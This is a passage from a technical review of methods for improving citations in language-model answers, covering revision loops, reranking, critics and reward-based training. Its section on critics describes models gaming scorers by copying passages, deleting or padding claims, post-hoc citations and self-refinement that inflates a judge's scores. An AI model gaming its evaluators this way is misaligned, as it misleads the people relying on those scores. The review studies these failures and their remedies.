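Citation recall rose on all three of A2R's datasets, which is some additional evidence that the loop helps. If the loop had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in eight. Citation precision also rose on all three, but it is measured on the same answers and depends partly on recall, so it adds little independent evidence.

Mody's work also shows why comparisons between papers need a wider margin than comparisons within one. An audit found that the scoring code sometimes credited a citation when the cited passages together did not support the sentence, which ALCE's rule forbids. Correcting this lowered citation precision from 56.2 to 50.9 for answers based on the full passages, although the answers and entailment scores stayed the same. A 5-point gap between two papers could come from a scoring detail like this.

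### Sampling four answers instead

Reranking is a simpler way to use several model calls per question than revision. In the original ALCE experiments, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. This takes four generator calls, one more than two rounds of IFL and fewer than two rounds of A2R. The four calls can run in parallel, while each revision in a loop needs the previous draft.

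In one set of experiments on ASQA, single ChatGPT answers scored 73.6 for citation recall and 72.5 for citation precision. Reranking raised these scores to 84.8 and 81.6. Even without reranking, ChatGPT's answers scored higher than IFL's refined answers, which reached at most 62.2 for recall and 67.6 for precision.

The next table compares the change that each method made to its own base model.

| Dataset | Method | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness |
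|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Reranking | +11.2 | +9.1 | −0.2 |
| ASQA | IFL, two rounds | +4.5 | +4.1 | +1.0 |
| ASQA | A2R, two rounds | +8.8 | +4.1 | +1.1 |
| ELI5 | Reranking | +18.2 | +17.8 | −0.6 |
| ELI5 | A2R, two rounds | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| QAMPARI | Reranking | +0.7 | +0.5 | +2.0 (recall-5) |
| QAMPARI | A2R, two rounds | +2.4 | +3.2 | +0.2 (recall-5) |

Reranking improved citations more than either loop on ASQA and far more than A2R on ELI5. A2R did slightly better on QAMPARI, but both gains there are small. Part of reranking's advantage arises because it chooses answers using the same score that measures the result, and human judges saw a smaller improvement. A2R also benefits from this overlap.

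Reranking works because a model's answers to the same question vary. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 11.2 points therefore implies that the citation recall of ChatGPT's answers to the same ASQA question typically had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and probably more, since many answers already had a perfect score and could not improve.

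Each method also has errors it can't fix. Reranking can only choose among existing answers, so it fails when all four contain the same mistake. Revision can correct a mistake the model makes every time, but it can also introduce an error into a correct sentence.

These comparisons are not controlled. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five passages and two worked examples, while IFL used one worked example and A2R's printed prompt has none. The versions of ChatGPT also differed, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Gao and colleagues tested a 16K version, the same type that A2R used, and it scored 76.2 for citation recall on ASQA, compared with 43.2 for A2R's base model.

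That gap of 33 points is nearly four times as large as A2R's gain from two rounds of feedback. Gao and colleagues found that including at least one worked example improves performance, so A2R's prompt may explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it. On ELI5, A2R's base model had about twice the claim recall that Gao and colleagues report (25.3 compared with 12.0) but much lower citation recall (9.4 compared with 51.1), so the questions or the scoring must differ too. A better prompt is still worth trying before a loop, because the two loops may have partly repaired problems that such a prompt would have avoided.

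A fair test would use the same questions, passages and prompt for four methods: a single answer, the best of four answers, a revision with fixed advice, and a revision guided by the critic. Lee and colleagues could have included reranking in either paper, since ALCE had already introduced it.

### Newer tests of revision

*Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026) tested a loop with some of these controls, though on facts in conversations instead of citations. The method divides a reply into single factual claims. For each claim, it retrieves four Wikipedia passages and has a language model decide whether they support it, refute it or don't contain enough information. It also scores each claim's fluency. The generator then revises the reply using these decisions and scores, for up to three rounds.

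The main measure, the fact score, is the share of units the evidence supports, out of those it can either support or refute. On HybriDialogue, a set of 1,111 test replies about subjects such as history and biology, Qwen3-8B's fact score rose from 73.2 to 79.4 in the first round, then to 80.7 in the second and 80.9 in the third. The first round supplied 81% of the total gain, similar to its share of the citation F1 gain in IFL. Ratings of how natural the replies sounded fell slightly in every round.

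Chen and colleagues also ran one round with different parts of the feedback removed. The version with fluency scores alone comes close to the control that IFL lacks, because it prompts the generator to revise without identifying which facts are wrong.

| Generator | No revision | Fluency feedback only | Feedback on the whole reply | Facts and fluency for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
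| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |

Averaged over the three models, full feedback raised the fact score by 3.7 points and fluency feedback alone raised it by 0.8, so about a fifth of the gain came without factual feedback. That share varied widely, from more than half for Llama to below zero for Mistral. If IFL behaved similarly, most of its gain would be due to the critic, but that is a guess based on a different task and different models.

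Chen and colleagues also compared Fine-Refine with Self-Refine, giving both the same fact checker and passages. After three rounds on HybriDialogue, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 with Self-Refine and 80.9 with Fine-Refine. Self-Refine increased the share of claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute from 54% to 62%, while Fine-Refine lowered it to 48%. With the same evidence, feedback on single claims seems to help more than feedback on the whole reply.

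On OpenDialKG, a second set of conversations, Fine-Refine raised Mistral's fact score by only 0.02 points, and Self-Refine lowered it by almost 10. Fine-Refine also needs a lot of computation. A reply has 8.2 units on average, so a round takes about ten language model calls: one to divide the reply, about eight to check the units and one to revise the reply.

Feedback helps only if the generator can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* with tasks where the critic cannot be wrong. They asked 19 models to write text that met simple rules, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, and the models had up to eight revisions to meet all the rules at once.

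Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size alone didn't determine the result, since Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 79% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 30%. When different models revised the same drafts, Llama still succeeded 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 8% to 34% for three other models. Failed loops often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

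The results show that a loop's gain depends on the generator as much as on the critic, so IFL's 6-point gain with ChatGPT doesn't predict how much the same feedback would help another model. Counting words is an unusual skill, though, and a model that does it badly may still be good at moving a citation. The strongest models followed exact feedback almost every time, so for them the critic's accuracy is likely to matter more than the ability to revise.

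Changing the text to meet a known rule is also easier than finding a missing fact. *Feedback Friction* (2025), an earlier study cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that models often kept their wrong answers even when the critique came from a model that had seen the right answer. That fits A2R's results, in which correctness barely rose even though the correctness feedback relied on reference answers.

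### Citation quality in current models

The better current models cite on their own, the less a loop can add. *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ASQA with five retrieved passages per question. The models' citation F1 scores, measured with the same entailment model that ALCE uses, were 70.7 and 73.2, respectively. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, they were 49.8 and 53.8.

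These scores are surprisingly close to those of much older models. Among the baselines in *FineRef* (2026), which trains a generator to correct its own citation errors, ChatGPT has an ASQA citation F1 of 73.1 and GPT-4 has 71.9, both from the original ALCE experiments. In CAGE, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with only seven billion parameters, has an F1 of 75.5 with ordinary prompting. The score must be missing something, because it is hard to believe that citation has not improved since 2023 or that Qwen-2.5-7B cites better than GPT-5.5.

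One reason may be that newer models add more from their own knowledge. Yan and colleagues divided the answers into single facts and checked each against all five passages together. The passages did not support 38% of GPT-5.5's facts or 41% of Claude's, and 63% of GPT-5.5's answers and 83% of Claude's contained at least one unsupported fact. Many of these facts may be true. According to the benchmark's labels, 338 of the 948 questions can't be answered from the passages, so a model that answers them from its own knowledge will have nothing suitable to cite. The entailment model may also wrongly reject some facts, since five passages are a lot of text to process at once.

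The loops leave room for improvement in citation F1. CAGE uses a separate trained model to map each part of the answer to the passages that support it before the generator writes anything. With no critic and no revision, this raised citation F1 on ASQA by more than 20 points, to 92.3 for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 for Claude, compared with a gain of about 5 points for IFL. CAGE also lowered both models' correctness scores by about 5 points, probably because the generator could no longer use facts that the map left out.

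Long research reports leave more room for improvement than short answers. *Cited but Not Verified* measured how often the cited page supports the claim when a model searches the web and writes a report. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 77%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69%. GPT-5.4 scored 48% and GPT-5 Mini 39%. For all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic.

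The figures for factual support may be too low. The program that extracts citations applies each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not be meant to cover. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about. This probably explains some of the difference from *Retrieved but Not Read*, which found unfaithful citations in only 2% to 6% of runs.

More searching reduced the share of supported claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a critic that only checks whether a source is on topic would have missed almost all of this decline.

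How a system selects its sources can matter as much as the model it uses. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on writing the related-work sections of 63 recent papers. When Claude Opus 4 worked as an ordinary search agent, 70% of its citations supported a claim in their sentence. The figure was 94% for a pipeline that combined Claude Opus 4 with GPT-4.1 and filtered and ranked the sources before writing. OpenAI's deep research system scored 40%. These models are now well behind the best available, but the gap between the two Claude systems is larger than any citation gain IFL or A2R achieved by revising a finished draft.

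## How a critic can be satisfied without a better answer

The gains reported for IFL and A2R are in automatic scores. These scores can rise because the answer has improved or because the critic has overrated it, and both reranking and revision tend to favour overrated drafts.

### Why selection inflates a score

Suppose a critic gives each draft a score S = Q + E, where Q is the draft's real quality and E is the critic's error. A constant error does no harm. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the error varies, though, the highest-scoring draft will usually have a positive error as well as good quality. When Q and E are independent and normally distributed, the share of the gain that is real is

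variance of Q / (variance of Q + variance of E)

Selection therefore works worst when the drafts are about equally good, because the critic's errors then decide the winner.

The lighthouse example shows how large the effect can be. According to Gao and colleagues, ALCE's entailment model catches 82.3% of the sentences that people judge to be insufficiently supported and misses 17.7%. Suppose the generator writes four versions of the answer, each with two supported sentences and a different unsupported one, so that true citation recall is 66.7% for all four. If we ignore false alarms, a single version scores 72.6% on average. The chance that the model misses the error in at least one of the four is 1 − 0.823⁴, or 54%. A program that keeps the highest-scoring version would therefore report an average of 84.7%, although true recall would still be 66.7%.

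### How much of the gain people confirmed

Gao and colleagues measured this inflation by asking people to judge the citations in 100 examples from their four-answer reranking test.

| Dataset and metric | Automatic score | Human score | Share of the gain that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation recall | 75.3 → 83.9 (+8.6) | 74.7 → 79.3 (+4.6) | 53% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 74.4 → 80.8 (+6.4) | 76.6 → 81.9 (+5.3) | 83% |
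| ELI5, citation recall | 52.8 → 63.0 (+10.2) | 50.8 → 59.7 (+8.9) | 87% |
| ELI5, citation precision | 50.4 → 60.6 (+10.2) | 52.4 → 60.6 (+8.2) | 80% |

The gain was real but overstated, since nearly half of the improvement in recall on ASQA disappeared when people judged the answers. The sample is too small to measure that drop precisely, but all four human scores rose, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

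People also rated how helpful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Ratings barely differed between ordinary answers, reranked answers and those of the weaker model Vicuna-13B, ranging from 3.7 to 3.9 on ASQA and from 3.5 to 3.6 on ELI5. Reranking improved the citations but did not make the answers noticeably more helpful.

A feedback loop may inflate scores more than reranking does. Reranking can only return something that the generator would have written anyway. If a trick appears in 1% of drafts, it can appear in at most about 4% of answers chosen from four drafts. A loop has no such limit, because the feedback gives the generator information about what the critic rewards.

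### Copying, deleting and padding

The two ALCE cheats described earlier, which copy the top search result or its first two sentences, look like an even bigger problem in a feedback loop. The last column below is the average of the three scores that A2R uses.

| Answer to an ASQA question | EM recall | Citation recall | Citation precision | MAUVE | Average without MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
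| Ordinary ChatGPT answer | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 62.2 |
| Whole top passage | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 20.8 | 78.0 |
| First two sentences of the passage | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 67.2 | 72.1 |

The correctness score detects the two-sentence copy, but it falls only 5.3 points when the answer copies the whole passage. The fluency score detects the whole-passage copy, but it comes from MAUVE, which can't score a single draft and so can't be used inside a loop. If A2R decides when to stop by simply averaging its scores, both copied answers would score higher than an honest one.

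Deleting claims is harder to detect because it is often the right thing to do. In the three-sentence lighthouse answer, removing the unsupported sentence about the museum raises citation recall from 66.7% to 100%. This improves the answer if the claim is false, but if the museum exists and another passage mentions it, the reader loses a fact that the generator could have cited. EM recall falls only if the museum is one of the expected answers, and no score falls if there is no reference answer.

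Models learn this shortcut when training rewards it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), researchers trained summarizers to score well with entailment models, and the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which are easy to get wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that an answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to write.

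Rewarding detail as well as precision led one model to pad its answers with correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it said he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from several training methods. One method's reward rose with the number of such claims.

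Padding would also raise citation recall. If the lighthouse answer gained seven accurate, cited sentences about the town's fishing fleet, its recall would rise from 2/3 to 9/10 even with the museum error uncorrected. Correctness would not fall, because EM recall doesn't penalize extra material. But on QAMPARI, irrelevant items in a list would lower precision.

The crudest critic would only count citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources exist. It scored the output of post-trained models (those tuned further after their initial training) above that of base models 86% of the time, mainly because the post-trained models cited more. Asking for citations also made the post-trained models invent more of them. Naboulsi considers reward hacking a possible but unproven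 cause, since the models may have been following instructions. A loop with a fixed set of passages can easily reject invented sources, but it still needs the entailment check to reject real sources that don't support the claim.

### Correct citations that the generator did not use

No ALCE metric can catch a citation that supports the statement but played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. Under their definition, a faithful citation must meet three conditions:

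- the document is among those retrieved;
- it supports the statement; and
- it had a causal effect on the statement.

A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The text and citation are identical to those of a model that based its answer on the passage, so an entailment model gives both answers the highest score.

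To test for this behaviour, researchers had Command R+, a model built for cited answers, answer real search questions from five passages. They took a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens, added it to a different passage and ran the model again. The model shouldn't cite a passage just because it contains a phrase like "Emperor penguin" with no context. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was a relevant passage the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

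The last figure is doubtful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted phrase. With the phrase, the model cited the already-cited passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without it, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen those passages for having a citation, so a high raw rate there doesn't measure the effect of the phrase.

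The control rate was zero for relevant passages that the model had not cited, so the effect was real. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. In one case, it named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited his biography. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead, although the biography was still there.

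These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model and the scoring rules were different. The model may also just be following the instruction to cite the passages, since the passage does contain some of the claim's words after the planting. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

A feedback loop makes faithfulness harder to judge. In A2R's Darth Vader example, the first draft already names James Earl Jones, and the revision adds a citation to that sentence. The passages were in the prompt from the start, so the model may have used one and omitted the citation. Or it may have answered from its training and looked for a matching passage only after the critic's feedback. Citation recall rises by the same amount in both cases.

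An unfaithful citation that supports the claim does little harm to a reader who only wants to verify a fact. It matters more when the reader can't easily check the source, as in law or medicine, or needs to know which answers to withdraw when a source turns out to be wrong. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a direct test that removes one passage at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. With five passages, this means generating five extra answers. The test can also miss real influence, because if two passages contain the same fact and one is removed, the model can still take the fact from the other.

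### Refinement loops that please only the judge

The clearest evidence that a loop can raise its critic's scores without improving the writing comes from an experiment on essays. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One language model acted as both judge and author, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the author revised it.

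The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge and the author each saw either one or three, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays for each model. Three human raters with a background in the humanities scored each essay using the same rubric, and no rater saw two essays from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both the judge and the human raters saw continued improvement. On the other parts, human scores levelled off after one round or fell. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human scores were still rising in the later rounds.

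A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so an inaccurate judge does not fully explain the gap. The gap was clear when the judge and author saw the same history, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and author to misread the rubric in the same way.

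One of the GPT-3.5 examples shows how little a revision needs to change to score higher. The average of the judge's five rubric scores rose from 5.8 for the original essay to 7.6 for the first revision and 8.6 for the second. In the second revision, the author mostly swapped in stronger words, such as "torrential" for "heavy", and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The next version was word for word the same, but the judge lowered its average to 8.0 and took two points off for detail. So the scores varied randomly as well as being inflated, and both effects would raise the final score in a program that keeps the best one.

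Self-Refine is close to this design. IFL and A2R are less exposed to the problem because their critics are separate from the generator and receive only the current answer. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is also less subjective than judging whether an essay has depth. For a prompted judge, scoring every draft in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution.

A case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests that the problem is not limited to older models or essays. An automatic optimizer revised the prompt of a system that had to explain its findings. The judge favoured certain technical terms, so the optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change.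 Because the prompt is shared, the added instruction also affects every later answer, whereas IFL's feedback affects only one question.

### When the critic grades its own corrections

In CiteEval's editing loop, the same metric suggests the edits and grades the result, taking off points for any edits it still suggests. Once the program has made the suggested edits, the metric will usually suggest fewer, so the rating should rise even if the edits were pointless.

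Xu and colleagues also ran this experiment on the development set they had used to tune their metric's rating formula. Even on separate test data, the metric's correlation with human ratings was 0.668, which leaves more than half of the variation in human ratings unexplained (0.668² = 0.45). The metric's ratings could therefore improve a good deal without people seeing any difference.

### Remedies and the failures they address

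**A different final evaluator** helps against inflated scores and circular grading, but it should differ in more than its prompt. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models scored an answer too highly when they shared their pretraining with the model that chose it, and using larger models did not solve the problem. Averaging the scores of five separately pretrained reward models worked better. On one summarization task, answers chosen this way beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for answers chosen by a single reward model.

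But separate models can still have the same biases. All five reward models gave higher scores to longer summaries with more copied text, and averaging the five did not prevent either bias. An entailment model and a prompted judge could likewise both accept a copied passage. The final evaluator therefore has to measure something the critic does not, such as whether the answer covers the question.

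Human audits can find errors that all the automatic critics miss. People should check the answers the loop has selected, because a critic's accuracy on ordinary drafts doesn't show how often the loop selects an answer because the critic misjudged it. The audit should also include questions that weren't used to tune the critic. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Auditors should compare the improvement in human ratings with the improvement in automatic scores, as Gao and colleagues did, and rate helpfulness as well as citations.

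**Requiring that no aspect gets worse** guards against trading one quality for another. With reference answers, a rule that allows a drop of at most two points would reject both ALCE cheats on their average scores, because EM recall falls by 5.3 points for one and 21.5 for the other. Both would pass a rule based only on citation scores if there were no reference answers.

A deployed loop could instead compare each revision with the previous draft. The entailment model would check whether the revision still contains every claim that the sources supported, much as claim recall checks an answer against reference claims. In the lighthouse example, the revision could drop the museum but would have to keep Ida Holm and the storm. This check would not prevent padding, because extra sentences leave the old claims in place. To prevent padding, the program could use a separate judge to assess whether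 the revision answers the question better than the first draft. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a similar comparison with the base model's own answer to keep their model on topic.

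## Training the generator on the critic's scores

IFL and A2R correct each answer after the generator has written it, so the generator makes the same kinds of mistakes on the next question. Developers can instead use the critic's scores as rewards during training, so that the generator's first answer is better. This also avoids one of A2R's main problems, because developers need correctness scores only during training, when the questions come with reference answers.

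### A reward for each sentence and each citation

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned ALCE's metrics into three rewards. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open model that rarely cited anything. Its citation recall on ASQA was 14.1 with two worked examples in the prompt. They first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's cited answers to about 3,000 questions, which raised citation recall to 74.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating ChatGPT, before any training on the rewards.

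The rewards work as follows:

- **Correctness:** Each expected answer that appears in the response earns 0.2, and each missing one costs 0.2. The whole amount goes to the token that ends the answer.
- **Citation recall:** Each sentence that its cited passages support earns 0.2, and each unsupported sentence costs 0.2. The amount goes to the last token of that sentence.
- **Citation precision:** Each relevant citation earns 0.2, and each irrelevant one costs 0.2. The amount goes to the citation's closing bracket.

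In the lighthouse example, the second sentence has an irrelevant citation to passage D, and the third makes an unsupported claim about a museum. Suppose the expected answers are "Ida Holm" and "1871".

| Part of the answer | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1, citing A and B | – | +0.2 | +0.2 for A, +0.2 for B |
| Sentence 2, citing C and D | – | +0.2 | +0.2 for C, −0.2 for D |
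| Sentence 3, citing E | – | −0.2 | −0.2 for E |
| End of the answer | +0.4 | – | – |

With one overall reward, the model would receive the total of 0.8 at the end of the answer and no information about which sentence lost points. The separate rewards put the penalties on the museum sentence and the two bad citations.

Because the rewards are sums instead of averages, they also favour longer answers. An accurate, cited sentence about the fishing fleet would add 0.4, as much as deleting the museum sentence. Length limits left little room for such padding. Training answers could have at most five sentences on ASQA and ELI5, and no answer could exceed 200 tokens.

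Huang and colleagues used the rewards in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several versions of an answer and then trains on the best one. They applied this sentence by sentence, with the model writing two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers and continuing from the eight highest-scoring results. For comparison, they had the model write 16 complete answers and kept the one with the highest total reward.

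In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring choices more likely. The reward for each token is

reward = aspect rewards at that token − β × log(current probability / original probability)

The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point, which helps preserve its fluency. β was 0.3. Two of the researchers had helped develop this way of placing rewards during the earlier ASQA experiments, which used critics trained on human labels.

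### What separate rewards changed

Rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. The citation F1 scores below are calculated from the recall and precision that Huang and colleagues report.

| Model | ASQA, EM recall | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, claim recall | ELI5, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with two examples | 40.0 | 72.8 | 13.5 | 49.2 |
| Llama 2 7B after imitation | 35.6 | 71.2 | 12.0 | 47.6 |
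| + one overall reward | 37.3 | 72.0 | 11.2 | 53.0 |
| + separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 60.5 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the ChatGPT version dates from March 2023, but the comparison between the two kinds of reward is still useful. On ASQA, separate rewards raised citation F1 by 5.9 points over imitation, and a single overall reward raised it by 0.8 points. Claim recall on ELI5 fell slightly with both kinds of reward.

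Rejection sampling used TRUE, the same entailment model that measured the final results, so some of the gain may come from answers that happen to score well on TRUE. Reinforcement learning used a different, smaller entailment model to save time, which makes its results more trustworthy. Reinforcement learning alone raised citation F1 on ASQA by 3.1 points with separate rewards and 1.6 with one overall reward.

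The researchers also trained models with some of the rewards removed, using rejection sampling on each dataset separately.

| Rewards used | ASQA, EM recall | ASQA, citation recall | QAMPARI, recall-5 | QAMPARI, citation recall | ELI5, claim recall | ELI5, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
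| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Training with only the correctness reward lowered citation recall on ASQA by 28 points. It also made the answers longer on all three datasets, probably because a longer answer has more chances to include an expected phrase. Dropping the correctness reward did much less harm on ASQA and ELI5, but it lowered recall-5 on QAMPARI by nearly 5 points. A developer who wants both correct answers and good citations has to reward both, and the right balance depends on the kind of question.

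A model can also raise its citation score by deleting unsupported sentences. Huang and colleagues tested their models on ExpertQA, which was not part of the training data. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the total number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. Deleting unsupported sentences alone would have raised the share to about 60%. Deletion could therefore explain more than half of the gain, but not all of it, because the number of supported sentences also rose by about 10%.

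The researchers then read 30 answers from the best model and classified its citation errors. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors: one mix-up of passage numbers, six redundant citations, and 12 cases where the model had misread the passages. For example, one passage describes *Kiske*, an album by the singer Michael Kiske, but the model listed "Kiske" as a band he belonged to. Training on citation scores had mostly removed the easy errors and left the ones that require careful reading.

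### Training only on answers that pass the critic

Reinforcement learning isn't essential. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, used a critic to filter training data instead. Their method, CaLF, starts with just four cited example answers and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes varied answers to a set of questions. A program creates more variety by swapping some of the citations.
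2. AlignScore, a small entailment model, scores the answers. The program keeps those that pass a threshold for citation recall, citation precision and correctness.
3. The model trains on the answers that passed.

The process stops when the share of answers that pass no longer rises. Most of the improvement came in the first three repetitions.

CaLF also gives more weight to the words that matter most for factual support, and it always gives citation markers full weight. In a sentence about who played a character in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name affects AlignScore's output much more than the word "of", so errors on the name count for more during training.

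With MistralOrca 7B, filtering alone raised citation recall on ASQA from 57.5 to 75.8, and adding the extra weights raised it to 84.1. Averaged over three runs, citation F1 was 81.5, compared with 62.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples. EM recall also rose, from 38.4 to 41.7.

Human judges confirmed the improvement when Aly and colleagues had them rate 90 answers from each of the two models. Citation F1 was 91.5 for CaLF and 72.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. But on ELI5, where the search results were often poor, CaLF's answers scored 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. CaLF's model stayed close to the passages even when they contained little useful information, while the other model added information it had learned in training.

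Another experiment shows how much a score can rise when the same model is used for both training and testing. The researchers ran a simpler version of CaLF with four entailment models as the filter, then measured every result with TRUE. The table also shows each filter's accuracy on a separate benchmark.

| Filter used in training | Accuracy of the filter (AUROC) | Citation F1 on ASQA |
|---|---|---|
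| DeBERTa | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| A newer T5 model | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Apart from TRUE, more accurate filters produced better citations. A filter as accurate as TRUE should have given an F1 of about 73, so roughly 8 or 9 points of TRUE's score probably come from using it twice. That is more than the 5.9-point gain of Huang and colleagues' best model on ASQA, although the two training methods differ.

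### Teaching a model to correct its own citations

*FineRef* trains a model to write an answer, label its citation errors and then write a corrected answer, all in one output. After training, the model needs no separate critic.

During training, two small models supply the correct labels. AlignScore checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence, and a reranker, a model that usually sorts search results, checks relevance to the question. Each citation gets one of three labels:

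- **Mismatch:** the passage does not support the sentence.
- **Irrelevance:** the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question.
- **Correct:** the passage supports the sentence and is relevant.

The irrelevance label can catch padding, such as accurate sentences about the fishing fleet, which would otherwise raise citation recall.

AlignScore may misjudge sentences with several sources, because it compares the whole sentence with one passage at a time. In the lighthouse example, passages A and B support the first sentence only when combined, so AlignScore could count either one as a mismatch.

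Two people checked the labels on 400 samples from ASQA and found them more than 90% accurate. This is higher than TRUE's agreement with people in the original ALCE tests, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The two checkers saw each label and judged whether it was right, which can make people more likely to agree with it.

#### Which corrections count as improvements

To create the first training examples, the researchers had a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, correct the generator's answers using the labels. They kept a correction only if it met all of these conditions:

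- Citation F1 is at least 0.8 and higher than in the first attempt.
- Answer correctness is at least 0.45 and higher than in the first attempt.

After one pass over these examples, the generator wrote its own attempts and corrections for three more passes. The researchers added those that met the same conditions to the training data, but replaced the generator's error labels with the ones from AlignScore and the reranker.

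The rule excludes corrections that fix only the citation, because the answer's content must also improve. In the Seoul example, the answer gives the right population but cites the passage about Daejeon. Fixing the citation would leave correctness unchanged, so the rule would keep this correction out of the training examples at this stage.

Reinforcement learning then uses a looser standard, with a separate reward for each part of the output.

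| Part of the output | Reward |
|---|---|
| First attempt | +1 if citation F1 is at least 0.7 and correctness at least 0.4, otherwise −1 |
| Error labels | (right labels − wrong labels) / number of citations |
| Correction, quality | +1 if citation F1 is at least 0.8 and correctness at least 0.45, otherwise −1 |
| Correction, gain | +1 if neither score is lower than in the first attempt, otherwise −1 |

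If the model labels four of five citations correctly, for instance, the second reward is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6.

A correction that only repairs a citation now earns the gain reward. An exact copy of the first attempt also earns it, since neither score falls. The model can therefore leave a good attempt unchanged, unlike in IFL and A2R. Without the reward for the first attempt, the model could earn the gain reward by writing a poor attempt that is easy to improve.

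#### How much the correction adds

With MistralOrca 7B on ASQA, the correction improved every score.

| | EM recall | EM recall, counting only answers found in the passages | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 38.6 | 30.3 | 77.4 |
| Correction | 43.1 | 36.5 | 84.7 |
| CaLF, one answer | 41.7 | 34.5 | 81.5 |

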